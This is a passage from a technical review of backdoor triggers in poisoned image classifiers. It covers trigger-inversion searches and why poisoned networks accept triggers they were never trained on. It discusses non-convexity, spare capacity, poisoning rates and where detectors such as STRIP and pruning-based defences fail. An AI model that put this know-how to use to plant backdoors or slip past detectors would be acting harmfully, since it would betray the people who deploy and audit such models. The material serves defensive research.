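Another test runs the search once for each class in the same poisoned network, which holds the network's design, training and general fragility constant. *Universal Soldier* (2023) did this with a small network trained on handwritten digits. For the classes without a backdoor, the search tended to find features of the digit itself, while for the backdoor's class it found features of the trigger. The paper cautions that in larger datasets, natural features may produce patterns as small as a trigger.

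Some classes are easier targets than others even in a clean network, so a difference between classes doesn't prove that a network has a backdoor. In the clean ImageNet network that Tao, Shen and colleagues searched, turning a loggerhead turtle into a snowbird took 432 pixels, and turning it into a kangaroo took 822. The test is more convincing if the same classes show no such gap in a clean network. Natural variation probably doesn't explain the gap that Qiao and colleagues found, because it was very large and held across 51 networks.

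### Comparing internal features

A third approach asks whether a pattern works through the features that normally distinguish two classes. Liu and colleagues take an image $x_v$ from the original class $v$ and an image $x_c$ from the target class $c$, and look for the smallest set of inner-layer features that can be swapped to exchange the network's answers. A mask $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and must satisfy

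$$g\big((1-M)\cdot\varphi(x_v)+M\cdot\varphi(x_c)\big)=c$$

$$g\big(M\cdot\varphi(x_v)+(1-M)\cdot\varphi(x_c)\big)=v.$$

Next, they compute a second mask in the same way, using images from class $v$ with and without the trigger. If the two masks overlap heavily or can replace each other, the trigger relies on the ordinary difference between the classes, and they classify the trigger as natural.

On the second round of TrojAI, the ABS scanner alone caught 254 of 276 networks with planted patch triggers but also flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding the feature test cut the false alarms to 19, so most of the patterns found in clean networks resembled ordinary class features. But it also reduced the number of poisoned networks caught to 198. So a pattern found in a poisoned network can look natural by this test, either because the search found a natural trigger there or because the backdoor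 shares features with the target class.

The test compares a pattern with the target class, not with the trained trigger. Comparing masks computed for both triggers could help show whether an alternative trigger uses the backdoor. Overlap would suggest a common route through the network but not prove it, since the chosen layer might combine signals that were separate in earlier layers. A lack of overlap would not rule out a connection, because different features can feed into the same later computation.

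Other experiments also suggest that planted and natural triggers work differently. A detector called STRIP overlays a suspicious image with many clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it usually does when the image contains a planted trigger. Tao, Wang and colleagues tried STRIP on images stamped with universal natural patches, using 20 clean ImageNet networks. In 17 of the networks, it missed at least 20% of the stamped images. They think the natural triggers get lost among the overlaid images because both consist of the same kinds of features.

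Wang, Ding and colleagues attribute planted and natural triggers to the same cause. They developed a training method that cut the success rate of planted triggers by a factor of about 55, but cut the success rate of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75. Part of the difference may arise because the method also discards suspicious training images, and a clean dataset has no planted images to discard.

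Retraining is a less reliable way to show that two triggers share features. According to *Isolate Trigger*, retraining with randomly generated images as triggers can bring a backdoor's success rate below 30% if the defender knows the target class. A moderate drop after retraining on a recovered trigger may therefore be weak evidence about that particular trigger. The much larger drop that Qiao and colleagues achieved with generated patches is stronger evidence.

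### How far the rival reading holds

The idea that clean models accept such patterns too is a poor explanation for very small universal patches. Qiao and colleagues' nine-pixel patches worked for only one class and were much smaller than the natural triggers in the table. Searching matching clean networks for patches of exactly nine pixels would strengthen the case against this explanation.

It is harder to rule out that clean networks accept such patterns when the patterns are larger. The 30-by-30-pixel patches that Sun and colleagues made cover 900 pixels, nearly twice as many as the natural patch that worked 93.8% of the time on a clean ImageNet network. Participants in their user study made patches that worked far more often on poisoned networks than on clean ones, but they made them by hand instead of optimizing them directly. The difference shows that the procedure picks up something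 specific to poisoned networks, but clean networks could still have triggers of that size.

An optimizer can usually find per-input perturbations that work on clean networks too, so the natural first assumption is that they do not depend on a backdoor. A high success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same search does worse on clean networks. Abad and colleagues tested their finished perturbations on clean networks but did not search for new ones there.

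To learn more from a perturbation made for one image, Sun and Kolter add it to other images. They tested two backdoored ImageNet networks of 1,000 classes each, one with a nine-pixel trigger and one with a single-pixel trigger. Ordinary adversarial perturbations aimed at the backdoor's class also worked on about 84% and 85% of other images. When they first smoothed each network with noise, much as Sun and colleagues had done, and computed the perturbations on the smoothed version, both figures rose to 99.5%. Perturbations computed on the smoothed networks but aimed at normal classes barely worked on other images, provided the perturbations were not too large. So a search on a single image can find a universal trigger, and testing the result on other images can show whether it has.

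## Non-convexity as an explanation

Clean networks rarely seem to have universal triggers as small as those in poisoned ones, so what poisoning does to a network must explain the smallest patches. Guo and colleagues state most plainly the view that non-convexity is responsible. They claim that a search always reaches some local optimum because of "the non-convex property of DNNs" (deep neural networks). They cite two earlier works for this and don't test it.

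Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, ran the search on both and sorted the results by appearance. Some of the unwanted patterns were very large or scattered across the image, some were compact but sat on top of the sign, and some covered the trained trigger and extended beyond it. Guo and colleagues then added penalties to discourage each kind. The search can clearly end in many places, but only a comparison with a convex model could show that non-convexity is the reason.

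The reasoning also has a gap, because a search would always return a pattern even if the function it minimises were convex. The colours and mask values all lie between fixed limits, and any continuous function has a lowest point on such a range. The difference is that a non-convex function can have several separate low points.

### Training runs, search results and trigger sets

Non-convexity in training could explain why two networks trained on the same poisoned data have different extra triggers, but not why either network has many. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the number of triggers depends on the rule the weights encode.

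One could test how much chance matters by training the same network on the same poisoned data from several random starts, then trying each network's extra triggers on the others. If the triggers depend on where training happened to stop, few should work on the other networks. Qiao and colleagues' 51 networks can't be used for this test, because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained network, each with a different patch. The natural triggers that Tao, Wang and colleagues found in clean networks mostly worked on other network designs too, which suggests that the data matter more than chance, at least for natural triggers.

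Non-convexity in the search objective could explain why repeated searches on one network return different patterns. Some of this non-convexity comes from the search formula rather than the network. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies a mask by a colour, and Tao, Shen and colleagues blamed this product for many local optima. The product is a saddle-shaped function of the mask and colour values, so the objective can be non-convex even if the network is linear.

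Repeated searches can also end at different patches when the penalty is convex. Suppose the penalty is zero for every patch that clears some threshold. Each search then stops at the first such patch it reaches. The usual penalty never reaches zero, but once the network is confident, it becomes so flat that a short search hardly moves any further. Qiao and colleagues started each single-trigger search from random colours and ran it for only five passes, so this flatness may account for some of the variety they saw.

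Some search methods produce variety by design. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, which runs for several rounds with a term that rewards diverse candidates, so it could return a varied list even from a single convex region. TopoTrigger also favours triggers whose pattern has few connected pieces within the image, which is unrelated to whether the set of working triggers is connected.

The remaining possibility is that the set of valid triggers is itself non-convex, perhaps with separate groups of working triggers and failing patterns between them. This would be a property of the trained network, regardless of the method used to search for triggers.

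### Many triggers from a linear rule

A small calculation shows how many triggers a backdoor can have without any non-convexity. Write a three-by-three black-and-white patch $t$ as nine numbers, +1 for each white pixel and −1 for each black one, and let $w$ be the trained pattern in the same notation. Suppose the backdoor fires when

$$w\cdot t=\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i t_i>4.$$

Each pixel that matches the trained pattern adds 1 to the sum, and each pixel that differs subtracts 1, so a patch with $k$ flipped pixels scores $9-2k$. The trained pattern scores 9. Two flips bring the score down to 5, which still works, and three bring it down to 3, which doesn't. The number of working patches is

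$$\binom{9}{0}+\binom{9}{1}+\binom{9}{2}=1+9+36=46.$$

So 46 of the 512 possible patches work, or about 9%, although the rule is linear and refers to only one pattern. If the pixels can also take values between −1 and +1, the working patches form a convex region, because any weighted average of two patches that score above 4 also scores above 4. Two of the 46 patches can still look quite different. If each has two pixels flipped from the pattern, with no pixel in common, they differ in four of the nine.

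The numbers are more extreme for larger patches. If a black-and-white patch of 30 by 30 pixels fires the backdoor when its dot product exceeds 400, which is proportionally the same threshold, then more than $10^{200}$ patches work, yet they make up fewer than one in $10^{41}$ of all possible patches. Random guessing would almost certainly never find one, but gradient descent would do so easily, because the gradient of a linear rule points the same way everywhere. A linear rule can therefore reproduce one of the main measured findings, that optimizers find working patches easily while random patches mostly fail.

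Now suppose the backdoor fires when $|w\cdot t|>4$. The inverse of every working patch also works, so there are 92 working patches. They form two clusters of 46, one within two flips of the trained pattern and the other within two flips of its inverse. The midpoint between the trained pattern and its inverse is uniform grey, which scores 0 and fails. Every other path between the clusters also includes a patch that fails, because $w\cdot t$ changes continuously along the path and must pass through 0. A network needs only two neurons to compute $|w\cdot t|$. One responds to the positive part of $w\cdot t$ and the other to the negative part, and their sum is the absolute value.

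A backdoor can therefore respond to many triggers without non-convexity, but responding to disconnected sets of triggers requires it. The checkerboard and its colour-swapped version may be disconnected in this way, since any linear rule that accepts both also accepts their average, which is grey.

In a real network, whether a patch works also depends on the image underneath. Suppose that for each image the set of patches that work on it is convex, and that patches $t_0$ and $t_1$ work on shares $a_0$ and $a_1$ of the images. Both must work on at least $a_0+a_1-1$ of the images, and on those images every blend works too:

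$$\mathrm{ASR}\big((1-\alpha)t_0+\alpha t_1\big)\ \ge\ a_0+a_1-1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

If the network's response to each image is convex and two patches each work on 90% of images, all their blends must work on at least 80% of images. A blend that works on 85% would make the valid set at a threshold of 0.9 slightly non-convex, but the response to each image could still be convex. A blend that works on only 20% would show that the response to some images is non-convex.

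Real networks can represent disconnected regions. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), each class region in a network with the common ReLU activation function is a union of flat-sided pieces, and two layers are enough to make a region disconnected. Under some conditions, a disconnected region also requires at least one layer with more neurons than the input has numbers. The first layer of the ResNet-18 that Qiao and colleagues used turns 3,072 input numbers into 65,536, so the network's width probably doesn't prevent disconnected regions.

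### The hyperplane analysis

By contrast, Wang, Ding and colleagues argue that a backdoor is an unusually flat region in an otherwise non-linear, non-convex network, and that such regions rarely occur in benign models.

Their argument starts from the flat slice of input space that holds every image stamped with a given patch, $\{x:Ax=b\}$, where the matrix $A$ keeps the pixels under the patch and zeroes the rest, and $b=At$. They call this slice a hyperplane, though a hyperplane strictly has just one dimension fewer than the space around it. A nine-pixel colour patch fixes 27 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, leaving 3,045 dimensions.

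The theorem by Wang, Ding and colleagues assumes that the trained trigger always works and that no other trigger does. Taken literally, these assumptions contradict each other. A patch made of the trained trigger plus one extra pixel counts as a different trigger, but it must work if the trained one always does. A network's scores also change continuously, so a patch with very slightly different colours will usually work too. Wang, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks don't fully meet either condition, and allow for similar patterns that work on, say, 90% of images.

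A more basic limitation is that the slice contains all the images that carry one fixed patch $t$, so it corresponds to a single point in the space of possible patches. The slice would be flat whether the valid trigger set were convex or broken into pieces, so its flatness is not evidence about the shape of that set.

The experiments are more informative. In the simplest one, the inputs were points in a plane, grouped into five clusters, one per class. The trigger set a point's second coordinate to 0.6. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained small networks at poisoning rates of 7.5%, 10% and 15%. As the rate rose, the backdoor's region came to resemble a strip along the line at 0.6, and the other working triggers lay near the trained one. But this trigger is a single number, so the experiment can't show how a network responds to a patch with a different arrangement of pixels.

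They also examined individual neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so it behaves linearly as long as the input stays on one side of zero. In a ResNet-18 trained so that only certain neurons carried the backdoor, the trigger made the inputs of those neurons positive. This did not happen without the trigger, or in a clean network. Two other network designs also had much higher activations on triggered images.

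If these neurons stay on one linear piece, their response is a linear function of the patch's colours. If the later layers also behave linearly, the working patches form a convex region, as in the example with 46 patterns. This is evidence against non-convexity as the cause of the extra triggers, because it suggests that a single linear rule could produce many of them. However, the researchers measured activations for the trained trigger, and a very different patch could switch some neurons off and others on, making the response non-linear.

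Piecewise linear activation functions don't seem to be essential. When Wang, Ding and colleagues used three curved alternatives, the trigger still worked at least 99.7% of the time. They suspect that trained networks mostly use the nearly linear parts of those functions.

Their training method resets neurons whose inputs are almost always positive and discards the images that activate those neurons abnormally. It sharply reduced the success rate of planted triggers. Discarding poisoned images is a simpler explanation for this reduction than the claim that near-linearity causes backdoors, although the reduction fits that claim too. In their tests on CIFAR-10, more than 98% of the discarded images were poisoned, and the method caught more than 98% of the poisoned images. A network retrained without those images would probably lose its backdoor whatever its geometry. The defence also failed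 against large patches, with triggers of 20 by 20 pixels still working 99.8% of the time.

Wang, Ding and colleagues infer from the general non-linearity of neural networks that flat regions are rare in benign models, but they did not count how often these regions occur. Their own results give some reason to doubt the claim. In four networks trained on clean data, natural triggers that covered 2% to 12% of the image had average success rates of 54% to 88%.

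*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) looks for the hyperplane in feature space instead, and alters the images with a neural network rather than a fixed patch. Because the feature extractor $\varphi$ is not linear, one convex region of feature space can correspond to several separate regions of pixel space. In the absolute-value example, the working patches form two clusters, but if the network computes $|w\cdot t|$ as a feature, both clusters fall in the same range of that feature, above 4. The shared feature region that Abad and colleagues propose could therefore correspond to either a connected or a disconnected set of triggers.

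### Separate optima in a connected set

Two searches that end at different patches may have found the same connected set. Suppose one patch works 99% of the time and another 98%, and the success rate along some path between them dips to 95%. The patches can be separate local optima, but at a threshold of 90% they belong to one connected valid set. The four to six clusters that Harikumar and colleagues found could also belong to one connected set, since they did not test patches along the paths between the clusters.

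The success rate may stay high along a curved path between two patches even if it collapses along the straight line between them. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) show this kind of connection for whole images in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*. They took pairs of photographs that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, confidently assigned to the same class, and found that blends of them often had a high loss. They then adjusted the worst blend by gradient descent, moving only at right angles to the line between the photographs. In one example, the largest change to any pixel was between 1% and 5% of the image's maximum pixel value. The loss stayed low along the whole of a bent path that joined the two photographs through the adjusted image.

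Adversarial images were harder to connect. Across 5,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, the highest loss along the straight line between the two images averaged 2.27. When one image in each pair was adversarial, it averaged 5.82, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the intended class. A path with several bends could still avoid the high loss. Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path in every example they tried to connect, including one in an untrained network. They conjecture that when inputs have enough dimensions, almost any two that receive similar predictions are connected by such a path.

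Other studies of class regions found similar results. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one image was adversarial and 1,000 in which one was altered random noise. They always found a path between the two images that stayed within the class. But the regions were not convex, since a blend of two photographs stayed in the class only about 80% of the time and blends of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that one or more straight lines connected every pair of correctly classified ships in a test set without leaving the "ship" region.

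These results make it more plausible that trigger sets are connected, but they can't prove it. A path between photographs can vary thousands of pixel values, whereas a three-by-three colour patch has only 27. Each patch along a trigger path also has to work on most images, not just one. And a connected region can split into separate pieces when only a few of its dimensions are allowed to vary, just as a straight line across both arms of a horseshoe meets it in two separate places.

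The maps that Qiao and colleagues made also don't show whether the set of valid triggers is connected. Their generator is a continuous function of its input noise, and the noise comes from one connected range, so the generator can only produce a connected set of patches, even if the valid set is in pieces. The transitional patterns between the two checkerboards may be working triggers, or they may be failures that the generator had to produce to get from one group to the other. Qiao and colleagues reported average success rates, which a few failures would barely change.

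### Testing the paths between triggers

The method that Fawzi and colleagues used for photographs would also work for triggers. Take two working patches of the same size and placement, and measure the success rate of closely spaced blends

$$t(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,t_0+\alpha\,t_1$$

on images that neither search used. If any blend falls below the threshold, the valid set is non-convex. To find out whether it is also disconnected, adjust the midpoint by gradient descent until it works again, then repeat the procedure on each half of the path. If every segment eventually works, the two triggers belong to the same connected set, at least at the spacing tested. The 50 patches that Harikumar and colleagues recovered from each network give 1,225 pairs to try.

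A failure to find a path is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found one. Proving that two triggers are disconnected requires a barrier that every path must cross, such as $w\cdot t=0$ in the example. For very small patches, an exhaustive test comes close to a proof. There are $3^9=19{,}683$ three-by-three patches made of black, grey and white pixels, and a computer could test them all on one network. The researchers could then link working patches that differ by one step in one pixel and count the separate groups. The linear rule would give one group, and the absolute-value rule would give two. A path through coloured patches might still join groups that are separate in shades of grey.

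The test also needs a control with a known answer, and *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) provides a model for one. Swaminathan and Akgün drew closed loops through images of one class and tried to fill each loop with a surface of images that the network also assigned to that class, which would be impossible if the loop went around a hole. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers. Simple blending filled 6.5% to 41.5% of the loops, depending on the classifier. The rest needed a finer mesh, with adjustments to images that fell outside the class.

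They then tried the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill the loop when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, the resolution of the test, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. A test of trigger paths could likewise miss a narrow gap between two groups. The absolute-value rule would be a suitable control because its two clusters are certainly disconnected, and researchers could change its threshold to find the narrowest gap the test detects.

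If non-convexity explains the triggers that look least like the trained one, the success rate should drop sharply along the straight line between each of them and the trained trigger, and curved paths should not avoid the drop. For two triggers that each work on 90% of images, some straight-line blends should work on fewer than 80%, the minimum if the set of triggers that work on each image were convex. If curved paths with high success rates connect such triggers, non-convexity may describe the shape of the set of working triggers, but it would not explain why the set extends so far from the trained trigger. Spare capacity, a shared feature region or a wide margin could each produce a large connected set.

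## Spare capacity as an explanation

A network with more capacity than its main task needs has room for a backdoor. There is much less evidence about whether spare capacity also makes the network accept triggers it was never trained on.

The idea goes back at least to *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which infers from the success of backdoor attacks that networks have "spare learning capacity". Its experiments removed neurons from backdoored face, speech and traffic-sign recognizers, starting with those that clean inputs activated least. The first removals had no effect, later ones disabled the backdoor, and accuracy on clean inputs fell only after that. So the backdoors relied on neurons that the main task barely used. *TrojanZoo* (2020) also reports that attacks tend to work better when clean and triggered inputs activate more distinct sets of neurons. Both results concern only the trigger used in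 training.

### Memorization capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum give spare capacity a formal definition. They consider a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of clean images, $h^*$ the correct rule, $\mathcal H$ the set of rules the model can represent, and $\mathcal C$ a collection of sets of images. The memorization capacity is

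$$\mathrm{mcap}(h^*,\mathcal H,\mathcal C)=\max\Big\{k:\ \exists\ \text{disjoint}\ X_1,\dots,X_k\in\mathcal C\ \ \forall b\in\{\pm1\}^k\ \ \exists\,\hat h\in\mathcal H\ \text{satisfying (1) and (2)}\Big\}$$

$$(1)\ \ \hat h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad (2)\ \ \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

This capacity is the largest number of sets that the model can label in any way while still classifying clean images correctly. For backdoors, $\mathcal C$ has one set for each possible trigger. Each set contains every image from outside the target class with that trigger stamped on it. The trigger must not change the image's true class.

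Clean images have zero probability of falling in a memorized set, because otherwise giving the set one of the two possible labels would make the model wrong about those images. The memorization capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity defined as the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Unlike the VC dimension, memorization capacity excludes the capacity that the main task uses.

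Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if the memorization capacity is at least 1. They assume a learner that chooses a rule with the fewest errors on its training set. A capacity of at least 1 means that, for some trigger, a rule in $\mathcal H$ gives the target label to all stamped images and the correct label to clean ones. That rule makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so the rule the learner chooses also makes none, though it may be a different rule. By a standard result in learning theory, a rule that fits enough examples perfectly will also be right about most new examples of the same kind. The chosen rule therefore gives the target label to most newly stamped images.

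To reach a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the attacker needs a number of poisoned images on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of clean images doesn't appear in this expression, so the poisoned images can be a tiny share of the total. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) similarly found in practice that once there were enough poisoned examples, enlarging the rest of the dataset hardly changed the attack's success.

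The theorem extends to several triggers. If the capacity is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once and choose a label for each. The proof is the same, except that the training set contains a batch of poisoned images for each trigger. The theorem therefore covers only triggers that appear in the training data.

Manoj and Blum also prove the converse, that no attack can meet their conditions if the capacity is zero. Suppose one did, and let $X$ be the set of stamped images. If clean images fell in $X$ with positive probability, a model that gave $X$ the target label would make mistakes on clean data, so the attack would not stay hidden. If they never fell in $X$, the backdoored rule would give $X$ the target label and the correct rule would give it the other label. Both rules would be right about clean images, so the model could memorize $X$ and its capacity would be at least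 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Manoj and Blum give an example with zero capacity. Suppose the clean data fill a disc, the correct rule divides it with a straight line through the centre, and the model can represent only such lines. Any other line through the centre mislabels two wedges of the disc, where clean data fall with positive probability. Only one rule fits the clean data, so an attacker cannot change the model's rule without causing errors on clean data. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex shapes in any number of dimensions, excluding the points that lie exactly on the dividing line.

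The result depends on requiring perfect accuracy on clean data. A line tilted by a hundredth of a degree would not meet the definition, though nobody would notice the difference in a real classifier. Zero capacity in this sense therefore offers less protection than the term suggests.

### An unused dimension

Spare capacity can come from a direction in which clean data never vary. Suppose that inputs have three coordinates and that the third is always 0 in clean data. A linear classifier with weights $(1,0,5)$ predicts the target class when the weighted sum is positive. The clean input $(-2,7,0)$ scores −2, so the classifier assigns it to the other class. Adding $c$ to the third coordinate gives a score of

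$$1\cdot(-2)+0\cdot 7+5\cdot c=5c-2,$$

which is positive for every $c$ above 0.4. If the attacker trained the model with $c=1$, then 0.5, 2 and 40 all work as well, although none of them was in the training data. Clean data do nothing to prevent this, because a classifier with weights $(1,0,0)$ would give the same answer to every clean input.

More generally, if inputs have $d$ coordinates but clean data lie in a subspace of $s$ dimensions, Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least $d-s$. Each unused direction can carry its own trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random pattern lies mostly in the unused directions, and it will probably work as a trigger if the correct rule leaves some distance between the classes.

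Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's errors would. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along that direction succeeds, provided the model is expressive enough. If the data form a Gaussian cloud that varies in every direction, the trigger's squared length must grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples.

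"Any size" in this theorem means that an attacker can choose any size, provided that training and the attack use the same one. It does not mean that a model trained with one size will respond to others. The paper's experiment on CIFAR-10 also used the same patch in training and in the attack. A three-by-three patch with a pixel value of 1 out of 255 worked 51% of the time, and one with a value of 30 worked 99% of the time. These figures measure how strong a patch must be for a network to learn it.

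The extra triggers in the three-coordinate example are also the least puzzling kind, because they are just fainter or stronger versions of the trained one. An unrelated trigger can appear if we add a fourth coordinate that is 0 in all the training data, clean and poisoned. The data doesn't determine this coordinate's weight. If the weight happens to be 4, perhaps because of its random initial value, adding anything above 0.5 to the fourth coordinate also makes a score of −2 positive.

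Poisoning doesn't cause that fourth-coordinate trigger, however, and a clean model with the same leftover weight would have it too. In a ten-class network, leftover weights would also favour different classes in different directions. But the small patches that Qiao and colleagues generated worked for the backdoor's class and almost never for the other nine. If spare capacity explains those patches, poisoning must somehow have biased the network's unconstrained behaviour toward that class.

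### Several trained triggers in one network

Networks have room for many triggers if each appears in the training data. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 with ten triggers at once, including a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, a colour filter and a slight warping of the whole image. Each trigger appeared on a different 1% of the training images, and all ten had the same target class. Averaged over four network designs, the triggers worked 98.5% of the time, and the weakest, the single pixel, 94.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 95.7%.

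This agrees with the theorem about $k$ triggers. When Li, He and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.02% per trigger, about ten images each, the average success rate fell to 33.3%. The same network designs had learned all ten triggers at the higher rate, so the drop came from too few examples rather than too little capacity.

They also added triggers to a ResNet-18 one after another. The single-pixel trigger worked 91.9% of the time at first, but only 41.0% after they added the checkerboard and 2.5% after the next trigger. Lack of room doesn't seem to be the reason here either, so later training can evidently erase a trigger that the network has room to keep. When four network designs, including ResNet-18, each learned all ten triggers together, the single pixel worked 94.0% of the time on average. It must therefore have worked at least 76% of the time in ResNet-18,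 even if it was perfect in the other three.

Li, He and colleagues plotted the networks' internal features for the ten kinds of triggered image and found separate clusters for different triggers. They think this separation explains how the triggers coexist. If untrained triggers worked because spare capacity gave each its own rule, they might form separate clusters too. But nothing in the training data rewards separate rules for patterns with no training examples, so those rules would need some other cause.

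One result does seem to involve untrained triggers. After learning the single pixel and the checkerboard, the ResNet-18 also gave the target class every time for an optimized patch and for a faint picture blended over the image, both of which appear to come later in the training order. Li, He and colleagues suspect that such triggers work because their pixels resemble those of triggers the network has already learned. That similarity would explain the result without requiring the network to have much spare capacity.

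### Why more capacity could mean fewer triggers

The training data determines less of a larger model's behaviour, which could produce more accidental triggers. But a larger model can also represent a narrower rule that accepts the trained trigger and little else.

The three-coordinate example shows how. The linear classifier gives the input a score of $5c-2$, and so accepts every $c$ above 0.4. A model with three added ReLU neurons could instead compute

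$$-2+50\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.9)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(c-1.1)\big].$$

The part in brackets is zero except for a small peak at $c=1$. This model has more capacity than the linear one and gives the same scores, −2 without the trigger and 3 with the trained trigger, but it accepts far fewer triggers, only those with $c$ between 0.94 and 1.06.

In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, each memorized exception is a single point. The rules in this example label the points between 0 and 1 and can switch labels at most $d$ times, while the correct rule switches $s$ times. Each exception takes two extra switches, one to enter it and one to leave, so the memorization capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. Clean data fill the whole interval, so a value slightly to either side of an exception has to get the ordinary label.

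High capacity doesn't guarantee a narrow rule, though. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, can fit any labelling of distinct examples. With plenty of training data, half with $c=0$ and half stamped with $c=1$, it would accept nearly every $c$ above 0.5, however large. The linear classifier accepts almost the same set of triggers. So the number of triggers depends on which of the possible rules the classifier learns, and not on capacity alone.

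The strength of the trained trigger matters as well. In the linear example, an attacker who trained with $c=10$ instead of 1 would need a weight of only 0.5 to reach the same score of 3, and the model would then reject every $c$ below 4. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They add a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to some of the training data for a linear classifier, then test it with a trigger of fixed strength. For the squared-error loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the amount that each unit of trigger adds to the score is approximately

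$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\,\alpha}{B+C\,\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ don't depend on $\alpha$. This rises to a peak at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. A model trained on a very strong trigger therefore responds less to a moderate one.

Flynn and colleagues found the same peak whether the data had fewer dimensions than training examples or more. It also appeared in results averaged over 25 training runs of a ResNet-18 trained to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned. The response to a trigger strength not used in training can therefore rise or fall while the model's size stays the same. Similarly, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that one trigger phrase generalized broadly and another hardly at all in language models from the same family with the same training.

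Regularization, which penalizes large weights, has a clearer effect in linear models. A trigger of length $\ell$ can change the score by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\ell$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. To make a score of −2 positive, a trigger must therefore be longer than $2/\lVert w\rVert$, whether or not the model was trained on it. With weights of $(1,0,5)$ this minimum is about 0.39, and halving all the weights while keeping the input's score at −2 would double it. Manoj and Blum use a similar argument to show that a learner with a limit on its weights can't comfortably fit poisoned data if the trigger is small compared with the distance between clean data and the class boundary.

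Flynn and colleagues' formula also shows why unused directions are a weak point. A trigger's direction affects the model's response through a factor that is largest where clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in that direction, the factor is $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Then only the penalty and the poisoned examples limit how strongly the model responds.

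### Experiments that vary model size

Several experiments have compared small and large models, but they measured how well the models learned the trained trigger. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* found that a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million reliably did. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) varied network width. In one task, the attack succeeded easily when the internal layers had at least 100 dimensions and became harder in smaller models, which were also worse at their main task. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of image backdoors, also concludes that larger models are more vulnerable.

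Limiting a model's capacity may prevent a backdoor without much harm to the main task. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) varied the complexity of its classifiers through their training settings and found a range in which they were accurate on clean images but rarely responded to the trigger. This supports the view that a backdoor needs capacity beyond what the main task uses. But the classifiers in that range had not properly learned the trigger they were trained on, so the result doesn't show whether a model that had learned it would also respond to others.

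Comparisons between different designs are harder to interpret. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) found the highest success rates in vision transformers and attributed this to their greater capacity, but its comparison with convolutional networks doesn't separate size from design. Li, He and colleagues tested five triggers on 20 ImageNet classes. A vision transformer learned all five better than a ResNet-50 did when the classes shared one target and 10% of the data were poisoned. But they started the transformers from pretrained weights and trained the convolutional networks from scratch, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

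*Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment to a test of untrained triggers. The researchers repeatedly trained poisoned networks and deleted their smallest weights. In one CIFAR-10 network with more than 99% of its weights gone, the trained trigger still worked 94.5% of the time, while accuracy on clean images had fallen to 11.4%, about the level of guessing. They then used trigger inversion to search full and pruned networks for triggers. The table gives the results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. The size of each recovered pattern is its total change in pixel values.

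| Trained trigger | Size, full network | Success, full network | Size, pruned network | Success, pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 196.8 | 71.4% | 68.0 | 91.2% |
| Colour patch | 78.7 | 48.0% | 29.8 | 99.6% |
| Clean-label trigger | 48.6 | 9.6% | 14.0 | 99.8% |

The searches found smaller and more effective patterns in the networks with far fewer weights, so a network evidently doesn't need a large surplus of weights to respond to a recovered pattern. Harikumar and colleagues also found varied working patches in four-layer networks, which supports the same conclusion.

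But pruning is a poor substitute for training networks of different sizes. Chen and colleagues chose pruned networks that had kept the backdoor but lost the main task, so clean features no longer competed with the trigger. A network that assigned nearly every input to the target class would also have a high attack success rate and accuracy near chance. The pruned networks can't have gone quite that far, since a pattern was still needed to produce the target class, but their success rates mean less than the same rates would in a working classifier. Each search returned only one pattern, which could be a cleaner copy of the trained trigger, so the results don't show how many triggers either network accepts.

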